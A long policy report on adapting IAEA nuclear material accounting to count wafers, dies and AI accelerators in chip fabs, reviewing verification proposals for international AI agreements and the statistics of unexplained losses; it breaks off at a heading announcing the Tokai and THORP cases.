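# Nuclear-style material accounting for wafers and dies in chip fabs

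## How nuclear material is accounted for and how chips are made

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody has taken nuclear material from them for weapons. Its main method is to compare what each plant declares it has received, shipped and still holds with what inspectors find on site. A chip factory, or fab, also takes in a countable material (blank silicon wafers), works on it for months and sends out a product. No inspection regime of this kind exists for fabs anywhere, and China's fabs would probably be the hardest place to start one. If states agreed to limit or register the chips that run AI, could inspectors account for a fab's wafers in the same way? That depends on how the nuclear system works in detail, and on what happens to a wafer between entering the production line and leaving inside a finished processor.

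### What safeguards are for and who keeps the books

Safeguards are the technical means by which the IAEA verifies that states are keeping their nuclear commitments. The main commitment comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to make or acquire them and to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model text for the inspection agreements, gives the objective as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion here means removing declared material for a forbidden or unknown purpose. Because unknown purposes are included, inspectors do not have to find a bomb or prove what a government intended, and missing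 material that the state cannot explain is already a serious matter.

The operator of each plant measures its material and keeps the primary records. A national authority collects these records and reports them to the IAEA, which checks the reports with its own measurements and observations. Under the 1972 text, the state must run this national system, and the IAEA must make full use of it and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. A fab version would therefore begin with a government ordering its own chipmakers to keep accounts in an agreed form, well before any foreign inspector arrived.

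The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three kinds of cheating that inspectors look for in a state with a full agreement: diversion of declared material at declared plants, undeclared production or processing at those plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Accounting is strongest against diversion from declared plants and weakest against secret sites. The IAEA learned this when nuclear material and activities turned up at undeclared locations in some states that already had full agreements. During the 1990s it improved its ability to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A ledger for a known fab has the same weakness, because it has no entry for a fab that nobody has declared.

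The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China and the United States, and none of them has accepted the full safeguards system. They have voluntary offer agreements, under which each state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA selects from the list. Unless a chip agreement copied this looser model, it would ask China and the United States to accept stricter controls on chips than they have accepted on nuclear material.

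Scale is less of an obstacle. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported visiting over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, far more than the number of advanced logic fabs in the world.

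### The material balance

A material balance area is a bounded zone for which the operator can determine how much material is in every transfer in or out, and how much is inside whenever someone needs to know. Key measurement points are the places in and around the zone where the material is in a form that people can measure, typically the receiving dock, the storeroom and the point where waste leaves. A large plant may have several material balance areas. A state may also ask for a special one around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that the accounts cover only what enters and leaves that step. Fabs guard their recipes closely and would want that treatment for much of the building.

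Each area has two inventories. The book inventory is pure arithmetic: take the last physical inventory, add every recorded increase since then and subtract every recorded decrease. The physical inventory is the sum of what the operator finds by measuring or estimating every batch actually on hand. Inspectors verify the physical inventory during the operator's count or soon after it, and the closing figure for one period becomes the opening figure for the next. The gap between the two inventories is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

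MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of increases, Y is the sum of decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. In an invented example, a fuel plant starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg, ships or discards 950 kg, and counts 447 kg at the end. The book inventory is 400 + 1,000 − 950 = 450 kg, and MUF is 450 − 447 = 3 kg. If the closing count had been 452 kg, MUF would have been −2 kg, an apparent gain of material.

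The IAEA then states, as its technical conclusion for each material balance area, how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and the limits of accuracy of that figure. Deciding whether anyone cheated requires a further judgement.

Some violations also leave MUF unchanged. If the operator of the fuel plant removes 5 kg and adds a false 5 kg to the recorded discards, Y rises by 5, PE falls by 5, and MUF stays at 3 kg. If 5 kg of unrecorded uranium enters the plant, passes through the process and leaves before the closing count, none of the four terms changes. The IAEA glossary lists overstated discards among the known methods of concealment, along with borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. Inspectors therefore have to verify the entries as well as the sum. For a fab, this means that somebody must check the scrap and the incoming wafers as carefully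 as the finished product.

### Items and bulk material

Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. Item material consists of individually identified units, such as fuel assemblies or numbered drums, which inspectors can count. Bulk material is loose or not individually identified, so inspectors have to weigh, sample and analyse it. Fuel pellets are small solid cylinders that inspectors could count in principle, but the IAEA classes them as bulk when they are numerous and nobody records each one.

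For an area that holds only items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. If the books list 200 fuel assemblies and the count gives 199, either there is a clerical error or an assembly is missing, and somebody has to find out which. For bulk material, MUF is unlikely to be exactly zero, because scales and laboratory analyses have errors and some material stays behind in pipes, filters and vessels, where the operator can usually only estimate it. This leftover material is called hold-up. Inspectors compare a bulk MUF with σMUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce, before they draw conclusions from it.

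Wafers are easy to count, but a count alone may not be enough to account for them. Even with nuclear items, inspectors check identity and content as well as number, because an operator could replace a real fuel assembly with a dummy. The IAEA's definition of an item facility also requires that the integrity of each item remain unaltered while it is there, whereas a wafer changes at almost every step in a fab. The wafer keeps its identity as it goes from a cheap blank to a disc worth thousands of dollars, and a count does not show which kind of chip the fab has printed on it.

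### Significant quantity and continuity of knowledge

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. The figure allows for manufacturing losses, and the IAEA uses it to plan how much material its inspections must be able to detect. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating it as the minimum for a weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that value, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore thinks the cost makes any such change politically charged. Budgets therefore have some influence on the nuclear threshold, but physics sets its rough size, whereas AI chips have no physical property that sets even a rough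 threshold.

Continuity of knowledge is unbroken evidence, from seals and surveillance, that nobody has touched, moved or swapped items since inspectors verified them. It lets inspectors return to a locked storeroom months later without measuring everything again.

Iran shows how much material accounting depends on monitoring and access. In June 2022 Iran decided to remove the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. As a result, the IAEA (2025) reported, the agency lost continuity of knowledge over the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and will not be able to restore it. These parts are made in factories, so they resemble wafers more than uranium does. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% was 440 kg that month, according to EEAS, the European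 Union's diplomatic service. At 60%, that is about 264 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the agency still could not verify the stock a year later, and in November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every bombed site, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The accounting rules had not changed in the meantime, but they assume that inspectors can enter the sites.

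### From blank wafer to AI accelerator

Chipmaking starts with a blank wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. Advanced fabs use discs 300 mm across and buy them from specialist suppliers. Each blank that enters the production line counts as one wafer start, the usual unit for measuring a fab's volume. Wafers normally travel in sealed plastic carriers that hold up to 25 and keep dust off them. In modern fabs, an overhead track moves the carriers between machines. Each wafer has an identification mark near its edge.

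The fab then builds the chip in layers, starting with the transistors and adding the wiring that connects them on top. Each layer takes a similar series of steps. One machine lays down a thin film, and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine uses light and a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip, to print that pattern many times across the wafer. After the coating is developed, other machines etch the areas it no longer covers or implant atoms in them, strip off the remaining coating, clean and polish the surface, and measure the result. The wafer then goes back for the next layer, so it passes through the lithography area dozens of times.

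Because of this looping, a fab floor holds a mix of wafers at every stage of completion. Unlike on a simple assembly line, two carriers waiting at the same machine may be months apart in age. The masks determine which chips are made on a wafer, so a phone chip and a data-centre chip made on the same process can go through largely the same machines.

Chipmakers rarely publish exact step counts for their leading processes, and the public figures are imprecise. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from the inspection-tool vendor Averroes, puts an advanced logic process at over 1,000 steps. The upward trend is clearer than the exact number. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, says the number of steps is rising at advanced nodes, including more layers that need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns.

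Time in the fab is slightly better documented. *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency*, from the staffing firm ALKU, gives about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for more advanced processes. Two to four months covers most of that range, though the most complex chips take longer. SEMI calculates that the average time a wafer takes to complete its process has grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that would double it in about five years. That seems too fast for any single process, and part of the growth may come from a shift in the industry's output towards more complicated chips. Either way, inspectors can expect wafers to stay in the fab longer than they used to.

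The length of stay matters for accounting because it sets the size of the stock. A rule from queueing theory, Little's law, connects the two in a fab that runs steadily:

wafers in progress = wafer starts per month × average months in the fab

The worked figures from here on use an invented fab, called the example fab. It starts 10,000 wafers a month and has 30,000 in progress, so the average stay is three months. Those 30,000 wafers would fill 1,200 carriers. If the stay lengthened to 20 weeks, or about 4.6 months, and the rate of starts stayed the same, the fab would hold about 46,000 wafers, and anyone taking a physical inventory would have about 50% more to count. The example fab finishes 9,300 wafers a month and scraps the other 700 along the way.

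Each finished wafer is tested electrically. Fine needles touch the contacts of each die (one chip's worth of patterned silicon), and the tester records which dies work. In the example fab, a wafer carries 90 candidate dies, a plausible number for large processors, and the yield, the share that passes, is 50%. A saw then cuts the wafer apart. Until then, a die's position on a numbered wafer identifies it. Afterward, the die is a loose piece of silicon no bigger than a large postage stamp.

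Packaging turns loose dies into a product customers can use. For an AI accelerator, a packaged processor for AI work, this usually means mounting one or more logic dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base that wires them together, then running a final test. The memory comes from separate wafers, often made by another company. I-Connect007's *SEMI Reports 2025 Annual Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Results* (2026) reports that worldwide silicon wafer shipments grew by 5.8% in 2025 and cites strong AI-driven demand for both logic and high-bandwidth memory wafers. One accelerator therefore draws on at least two supplies of wafers, and a logic fab's records cover only the logic wafers.

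ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a range of four to eight weeks for final assembly and test, and ALKU estimates about six. With time in the fab included, an accelerator that leaves the packaging plant in December probably entered production as a blank wafer between June and August. Packaging often happens in a different building from the fab, and sometimes in a different country, so an agreement would have to specify whose records cover the dies in transit.

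### Which nuclear terms fit a fab

A nuclear fuel plant turns bulk material into items. Powder becomes pellets, which go into fuel rods and assemblies that the operator can identify individually. A fab starts with numbered wafers, but the saw cuts each one into dozens of dies, and individually numbered units reappear only with the packaged accelerators. Between the saw and the package, loose dies are the equivalent of a fuel plant's pellets, unless each die carries an electronic identity that an inspector can read. The accounts should therefore be tightest for whole wafers and finished accelerators, and the dies in between need the most thought.

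Other nuclear accounting terms fit chip fabs less well than they seem to. Nuclear scrap, for instance, is material the plant can recycle, and it keeps its value as uranium or plutonium. A fab's scrap is wafers and dies it has rejected and removed from production, and an inspector would want to know whether they are really useless.

| Nuclear term | Nearest fab term | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feed material | Blank wafers | Doubtful: a blank can become almost any kind of chip |
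| Material balance area | The production floor, or the packaging plant | Good |
| Key measurement point | Wafer entry, electrical test, shipping dock | Good |
| Book inventory | The fab's production records | Good |
| Physical inventory | A count of wafers in progress and in store | Good, though the line keeps running during the count |
| Item material | Numbered wafers, packaged accelerators | Good for the count; the number does not reveal the design |
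| Bulk material | Loose dies | Doubtful: countable, but perhaps not individually identified |
| Hold-up | Wafers inside machines | Doubtful: the fab can locate and count them |
| Scrap | Scrapped wafers and failed dies | Doubtful: nuclear scrap is recyclable by definition |
| Undeclared production at a declared plant | Printing an undeclared design on declared wafers | Doubtful: the wafer count still balances |
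| Significant quantity | Some number of AI accelerators | Doubtful: physics supplies no threshold |

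## Proposals to account for AI chips at the factory

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have suggested that inspectors check what chip fabs produce, usually as part of a larger plan for verifying an AI agreement between states. The terms of the agreement would determine how good the factory accounts had to be.

### Which agreements would need factory accounts

A cap on the number of AI chips would require the most thorough accounting. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would let the treaty's governing council limit annual production of AI chips, so that no party could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. To verify such a limit, inspectors would need a total that includes any dies the fab has not reported. The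 example fab makes 418,500 good dies a month (9,300 × 90 × 50%), or 5.02 million a year. If its limit were 5 million, a counting error of half a percent could hide the breach.

A chip registry lists each chip with an identifier, an owner and a location, but sets no limit. Inspectors can test it by choosing entries at random and asking to see the chips. This would reveal listed chips that are missing from the building, but not chips that were never listed. Factory accounts would cover this gap, because the number of new entries should match the number of good dies the fab made, minus losses in packaging.

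A halt to large training runs depends less directly on factory accounts. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training) and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors cannot tell from a wafer count what a chip is computing, so they would have to monitor the chips in data centres. Factory accounts would help to show that there are no stocks of chips outside the monitored buildings.

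Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that looking for secret data centres would be less reliable than accounting for chips at the factory. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could hide several such sites and train one model across all of them. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips.

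The draft treaty also mentions banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring production proves infeasible. Inspectors would then have to confirm that fabs were making only other kinds of chip. Wafer counts would help little, because inspectors would need to know which designs the fabs were printing.

### Baker's 2023 design

The most systematic list of checks is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University. The design is meant to show that inspectors could verify the quantity, location and integrity of AI chips mainly with methods that have already worked in nuclear arms control. Baker says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

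The design assumes a treaty that gives states three duties. They must ensure that cutting-edge AI chips on their territory have certain built-in features, including a unique identifier. They must report to an international organisation the locations, specifications and identifiers of these chips and of the machines that make them. They must also keep chips of data-centre quality in production facilities, data centres, storage sites or facilities for destroying old chips, except for limited periods in transit.

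Inspectors would look for two violations: large numbers of AI chips at undeclared places, and large numbers without the required features. Baker does not expect the system to find every stray chip. The appendix lists the ways chips could reach an undeclared place and gives checks for each.

| Route to an undeclared place | Checks in Baker's design |
|---|---|
| Declared machines make more chips than the fab reports | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; monitoring of the fab's purchases of materials; continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter and exits |
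| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Inspections to look for machines; checks of the building against its declared design, to find secret rooms; monitoring of purchases; monitoring of what enters and leaves |
| A state runs an undeclared fab | Satellites and other national intelligence; monitoring of sales by fab suppliers; challenge inspections of suspicious sites |
| Someone removes chips from a data centre or store | Inspections of randomly chosen chips from the declared list; video surveillance |
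| Someone removes chips in transit | Video surveillance on the way; random inspections at data centres and stores |
| Someone removes chips or machines from a facility that should destroy them | Inspectors present during destruction; unattended surveillance equipment; or a storage period long enough to make the chips obsolete first |

A second group of checks would look for chips that had already been diverted. Satellites, purchase records and challenge inspections could reveal an undeclared data centre. At declared data centres, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, search the other rooms, check for hidden rooms and watch the exits to stop anyone moving chips during the visit. To catch tampering, they would use cameras and examine random samples of chips, including some soon after production. Interviews and tips from insiders would support these checks.

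Baker derives from this list at least five layers of defence against secret possession and use of many AI chips. At least two checks cover each route out of the declared system, at least two more cover each way of hosting the chips, and human sources are the fifth layer. Inspections, video and human sources provide three layers against tampering at declared locations. Baker tentatively calls the system highly reliable, and thinks some combinations of checks could detect each attempted violation with at least 90% probability.

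The number of layers is a poor guide to the chance of detecting cheating unless the layers can fail independently. A government that directed the cheating might control the fab, its electricity supplier, its domestic suppliers of materials and the staff whom inspectors interview, so several layers could fail together. An undeclared fab that bought its machines from a foreign supplier would be harder to hide, because someone outside the state would have records of the sale.

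Baker also relies on the good record of nuclear verification, but that record is weaker evidence for chip accounting than it appears. Baker's review finds no case in which a state attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. The accounts may have deterred any such attempt, but they have not been tested against the kind of determined attempt that worries chip negotiators.

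Monitoring the exits has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving certain factories. They only had to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. In the example fab, one carrier of 25 finished wafers holds about 1,125 good dies and would fit in the boot of a car, so exit monitoring would have to be much more intrusive to give the same assurance.

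The first row of the design contains most of the ingredients of a material balance. Purchases of materials measure what goes into the fab, instruments on machines measure what happens inside, and exit monitoring measures what comes out. But Baker uses these measurements as separate alarms. The appendix has no equation that compares them, no estimate of how much they might differ in an honest fab, and no rule for scrap.

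The design's most important gap is the lack of a rule for scrap. If the example fab secretly finished the 700 wafers it records as scrapped each month, they would hold 31,500 good dies at the normal yield. Baker's proposed inspections would verify the destruction of old chips and machines, and would have to be extended to wafers that never became chips. The design also leaves open how the machine instruments would work, although Baker's rough cost estimates assume that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production.

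### What later proposals add

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of detecting unauthorised training and data centres. One is to inspect fabs to find out how many chips they make and whether the chips follow any agreed hardware rules. The paper's summary gives the purpose of these inspections but no method of counting. The paper also points out that a state could evade checks on customs data by making its chips at home. This is one reason China's fabs matter so much. A chip made and installed in the same country never appears in trade statistics, so the factory may be the only place to count it reliably.

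Scher and Thiergart come closer to material accounting. Their list of mechanisms includes a register of important production facilities and a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. It also includes inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs, using human inspectors, cameras and interviews. Inspectors would check that a fab has its declared capacity and is not making or distributing chips without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart write that this "includes inventory audits", but do not specify what the auditors would count, how often, or what size of discrepancy they would accept.

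Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible in less than a year. That seems plausible for getting inspectors and cameras into a building, if the government agrees. It seems less plausible for building a full set of accounts that could withstand the adversary they assume, a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They are less confident about tracking raw materials and components, which they expect to take one to three years, and they leave many details of tracking chip production to future work.

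Two longer reports followed in July 2025. In one of them, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that states could verify hardware supply chains at choke points such as fabrication, ideally with chain-of-custody requirements. They describe this passage as an outline of the problem, not a proposed solution. The checks they mention would establish that the hardware matches its expected design and that security measures are in place, but not how many chips the fab made. A fab could therefore present only chips that match the approved design and still hide others.

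The other report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification and is mostly about how data centres use their chips. To detect hidden clusters, it proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen AI chips from manufacturing to destruction. Owners of small quantities might be exempt, and chips already in circulation would be a challenge. The report focuses on uses of thousands of chips over several months, so the scheme can tolerate losing track of some chips. But as with a registry, random checks can only cover chips that are on the list, so inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the fab had listed all its output.

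Baker and colleagues also cite an interview with someone experienced in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Inspectors could use these records to look for undeclared designs. The records would probably be more useful for catching a dishonest manager than a government, which could order the company to approve the change and keep it secret.

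### The draft treaty's article on chip production

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that incorporates these ideas. Article VI covers every facility that the treaty's technical body judges to be making, or potentially making, AI chips. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. New chips would remain monitored through sale and transfer until someone installed them in a declared cluster. Including memory is sensible because a second count from separate factories would make it harder to hide finished products.

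If the technical body cannot track production at a facility, the article requires that facility to stop making AI chips until acceptable measures are in place. This would give the fab operator a strong commercial reason to cooperate, and a state could not keep production going by prolonging an argument about access. The strength of the clause depends on how "acceptable measures" are defined.

The draft leaves the definitions of "AI chips" and "production facilities", along with the monitoring methods, to an annex that nobody has written yet. Article VI therefore contains no balance equation and no estimate of measurement error. It also has no rule for fab scrap, though the preceding article, on gathering chips into monitored facilities, comes close. That article treats broken, defective and surplus AI chips as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it bars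 anyone from salvaging their parts without permission.

Whether this rule applies inside the fab depends on the missing definitions. If a failed die counts as a defective AI chip, the example fab would have to destroy 418,500 failed dies a month under supervision. If a die becomes an AI chip only after packaging, the rule does not apply to any of these dies, and a good die falsely recorded as a failure could be removed from the accounts before the treaty's controls on defective chips began.

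The drafters write in one note that AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips, such as those for phones, by their large memory capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. But in another they warn that it is difficult to judge a chip's function from the outside. These claims may both be right at different stages of production. The memory stacks are obvious on a finished accelerator, but manufacturers add them only during packaging. At the fab, inspectors would have to recognise the circuits on the wafer or get access to the design, which is among the things a chipmaker most wants to protect.

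The drafters also base their case for feasibility on the industry's concentration. They estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three plants support the process used for most AI chips. They acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain. A US-China agreement would have to cover that supply chain too, and inspectors in Taiwan could not count its output.

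### Current law

Existing US measures mostly apply after a chip leaves the factory. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report chips that they learn have gone to the wrong place or user. It would not require a fab to reconcile its wafer starts with its output. Its favoured method locates a chip by the response time of signals between the chip and known servers. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take two to four years to implement, and they doubted whether current chips could protect the secret keys it depends on. Even if the method worked perfectly, an export rule of this kind would not cover a Chinese-designed accelerator that a Chinese fab makes for a Chinese data centre.

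## How nuclear inspectors judge an unexplained loss

In the earlier fuel plant example, material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg of uranium. Whether that is suspicious depends on how accurately the plant can measure its receipts, shipments and stock. In a fab, the statistics for judging such a gap would matter wherever inspectors could not count a quantity and had to estimate it.

### How measurement errors combine

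Each of the four terms in the MUF equation has its own error. The equation subtracts some quantities from others, but the errors still accumulate. If they are independent, their squares add:

σMUF = √(σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²)

Suppose the fuel plant's standard deviations are 1 kg for the opening inventory, 2 kg for receipts, 2 kg for shipments and discards, and 1 kg for the closing inventory. Then σMUF is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1), or about 3.2 kg. A MUF of 3 kg is less than one standard deviation from zero, so measurement error alone could easily produce it.

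A small error that is the same in every measurement can add more to the total uncertainty than a larger random error. Suppose the 1,000 kg of receipts arrives in 100 drums. If the scale has a random error of 50 g on each drum, the errors partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 0.5 kg (50 g × √100). If the scale also has a calibration error of 20 g that is the same for every drum, the errors add up to 2 kg (20 g × 100), four times as much. Weighing the drums again on the same scale would reduce the random error but not the calibration error, which the plant can estimate only by weighing known standards.

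σMUF leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped weight. It also leaves out material that nobody has measured, such as powder stuck inside a machine.

### Setting the alarm

Inspectors begin by assuming that the true loss is zero. MUF should then follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σMUF. About 95.4% of results would fall within 2σ of zero and 99.7% within 3σ. In the example, a 2σ alarm would go off at 6.3 kg and a 3σ alarm at 9.5 kg. If inspectors look only for losses, the false alarm rates are 2.3% and 0.13%.

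A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more diversions. If a loss equals the threshold, measurement error will push the observed MUF below the threshold half the time, and the alarm will not go off. Inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it exceeds the threshold by some margin.

The IAEA's outside advisory group on safeguards recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms in less than 5% of tests (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). A threshold of 1.645σ gives a 5% false alarm rate, and a loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645σ to be detected 95% of the time. The smallest loss that can be detected at these rates is therefore 3.29σ, or about 10 kg in the example.

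False alarms are expensive because the operator may have to stop production to investigate. Kuperman and colleagues say frequent false alarms have also led operators to ignore alarms or switch off the equipment, which makes detection worse. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, thinks inspectors should still accept more false alarms, as airports did after the September 2001 attacks. This argument is stronger for plutonium than for a product whose loss would not be catastrophic.

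### Why large plants are harder

The IAEA publishes the relative error it expects when a plant closes a material balance. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and regards them as achievable in normal operation. The last column shows the error each value would give for a balance covering 1,000 kg.

| Type of plant | Expected error (one standard deviation) | 3σ alarm on 1,000 kg |
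|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 6 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 9 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 15 kg |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 24 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 30 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 120 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 750 kg |

Measurement errors are smallest for clean, uniform material and largest for scrap. Errors for real scrap can be larger than the table suggests. In the mid-1990s, according to press reports, fuel scrap at Tokai, a Japanese nuclear site, contained 100–150 kg of plutonium. Lyman reports measurement errors of 10–50% for the heavily contaminated part. Even a 10% error on a stock of 150 kg would give a standard deviation of 15 kg, and inspectors could meet the 95% standard only for losses of about 49 kg (six significant quantities) or more. In 1998 the operator agreed to a five-year programme to make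 the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse it properly.

At a large plant, even a small percentage error is a lot of material. The usual example is Rokkasho, a Japanese plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium (1%). A 1% error in that plutonium is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. A 3σ alarm would go off only at 240 kg, or 30 significant quantities.

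These are still design figures, since nobody has yet had to close a balance on a full year of commercial production at the plant. In 2014, Kuperman and colleagues reported that commercial operation was due to start in 2016. The plant was still unfinished in September 2026 after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

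The next table gives the chance of an alarm at each of three thresholds, assuming a normal distribution and an annual balance with a σMUF of 80 kg.

| Plutonium removed in a year | Alarm at 132 kg (1.645σ) | Alarm at 160 kg (2σ) | Alarm at 240 kg (3σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 80 kg | 26% | 16% | 2% |
| 160 kg | 64% | 50% | 16% |
| 240 kg | 91% | 84% | 50% |
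| 320 kg | 99% | 98% | 84% |

With the most sensitive alarm, removing one significant quantity raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%, so the annual balance is almost useless for detecting a theft of that size. To detect 8 kg with 95% probability and 5% false alarms, σMUF would have to be about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the throughput, which is about 33 times smaller than the IAEA's expected value. Shirley Johnson, former head of the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7–0.8% would leave the system far from its goal.

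### More frequent balances

Closing the balance more often can reduce the error, because less material passes through in each period. At Rokkasho's design rate, about 154 kg of plutonium would pass through in a week, so a 1% error would be 1.5 kg. A 3σ alarm at 4.6 kg would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg about 99% of the time and give a false alarm about once in 14 years. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for weekly balances in a 1990 paper.

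A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. Near-real-time accountancy tries to avoid this. The operator keeps detailed, continuously updated records and gives the IAEA access to them. Where nobody can measure the material inside a machine, the operator estimates it and states the uncertainty.

These estimates bring back much of the error. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6% for a system that measures plutonium inside the process at Rokkasho. As an illustration, if the equipment held 50 kg at the start and end of the week, each estimate would have an error of 3 kg. If the two errors were independent, σMUF would rise from 1.5 kg to √(1.5² + 3² + 3²), or about 4.5 kg, and the chance that a 3σ alarm would catch a loss of 8 kg would fall from 99% to about 11%. An error that stayed the same from week to week would add less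 to σMUF because it would cancel between the opening and closing inventories.

Weekly balances are also less useful against slow diversion. Someone who removes 8 kg evenly over a year takes about 150 g a week, too little for a weekly test to detect. The IAEA therefore also adds up MUF over successive periods. The annual total would have a standard deviation of only about 11 kg if all the weekly errors of 1.5 kg were random, but 80 kg again if they all came from the same calibration error.

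More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 52 weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year, so inspectors who want frequent balances usually have to accept a higher alarm threshold for each one.

Monitoring can also narrow the gap. It doesn't reduce σMUF, but it makes it harder to remove material without leaving other evidence. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras that monitor spent fuel on its way into the process. Inspectors can also arrive at random times with little notice. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover much of a reprocessing plant, because it has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

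### Three ways to hide a diversion

The IAEA distinguishes several methods of concealment by where the missing material would show up in the accounts. Three matter most here, and a hypothetical diversion of 5 kg from the fuel plant can illustrate each.

Diversion into MUF relies on measurement error to hide the loss. The operator removes 5 kg and honestly records a closing inventory of 442 kg instead of 447 kg. MUF rises from 3 kg to 8 kg, which would set off a 2σ alarm but not a 3σ alarm. If the operator removed only 3 kg, MUF would be 6 kg and neither alarm would go off. The method works best at plants with poor measurements or very large throughput.

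Diversion into D relies on false records. The operator removes 5 kg from the storage drums but still declares 447 kg, so the reported MUF stays at 3 kg. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring the drums themselves. The D statistic is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' measurements, scaled up from the sample to the whole stock. An accurate remeasurement here would give a MUF of 8 kg instead of 3 kg. The inspectors' own errors also limit this test, so a diverter might prefer to take a little from many drums.

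"MUF tuners" are entries that an operator can use to adjust the balance if nobody verifies them. They include discards, transfers to waste, nuclear losses such as radioactive decay, and corrections to earlier records. The false discard of 5 kg in the earlier example was a MUF tuner. Waste entries are convenient for this because waste is hard to measure. If the plant declares 20 kg of uranium in waste and only 15 kg is there, the discrepancy is just one standard deviation at the IAEA's expected error of 25%. A fab's entries for scrapped wafers and failed dies could serve the same purpose.

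### Tokai and THORP

Three real cases show how long it can take to explain a discrepancy, even in countries that cooperate with inspectors.

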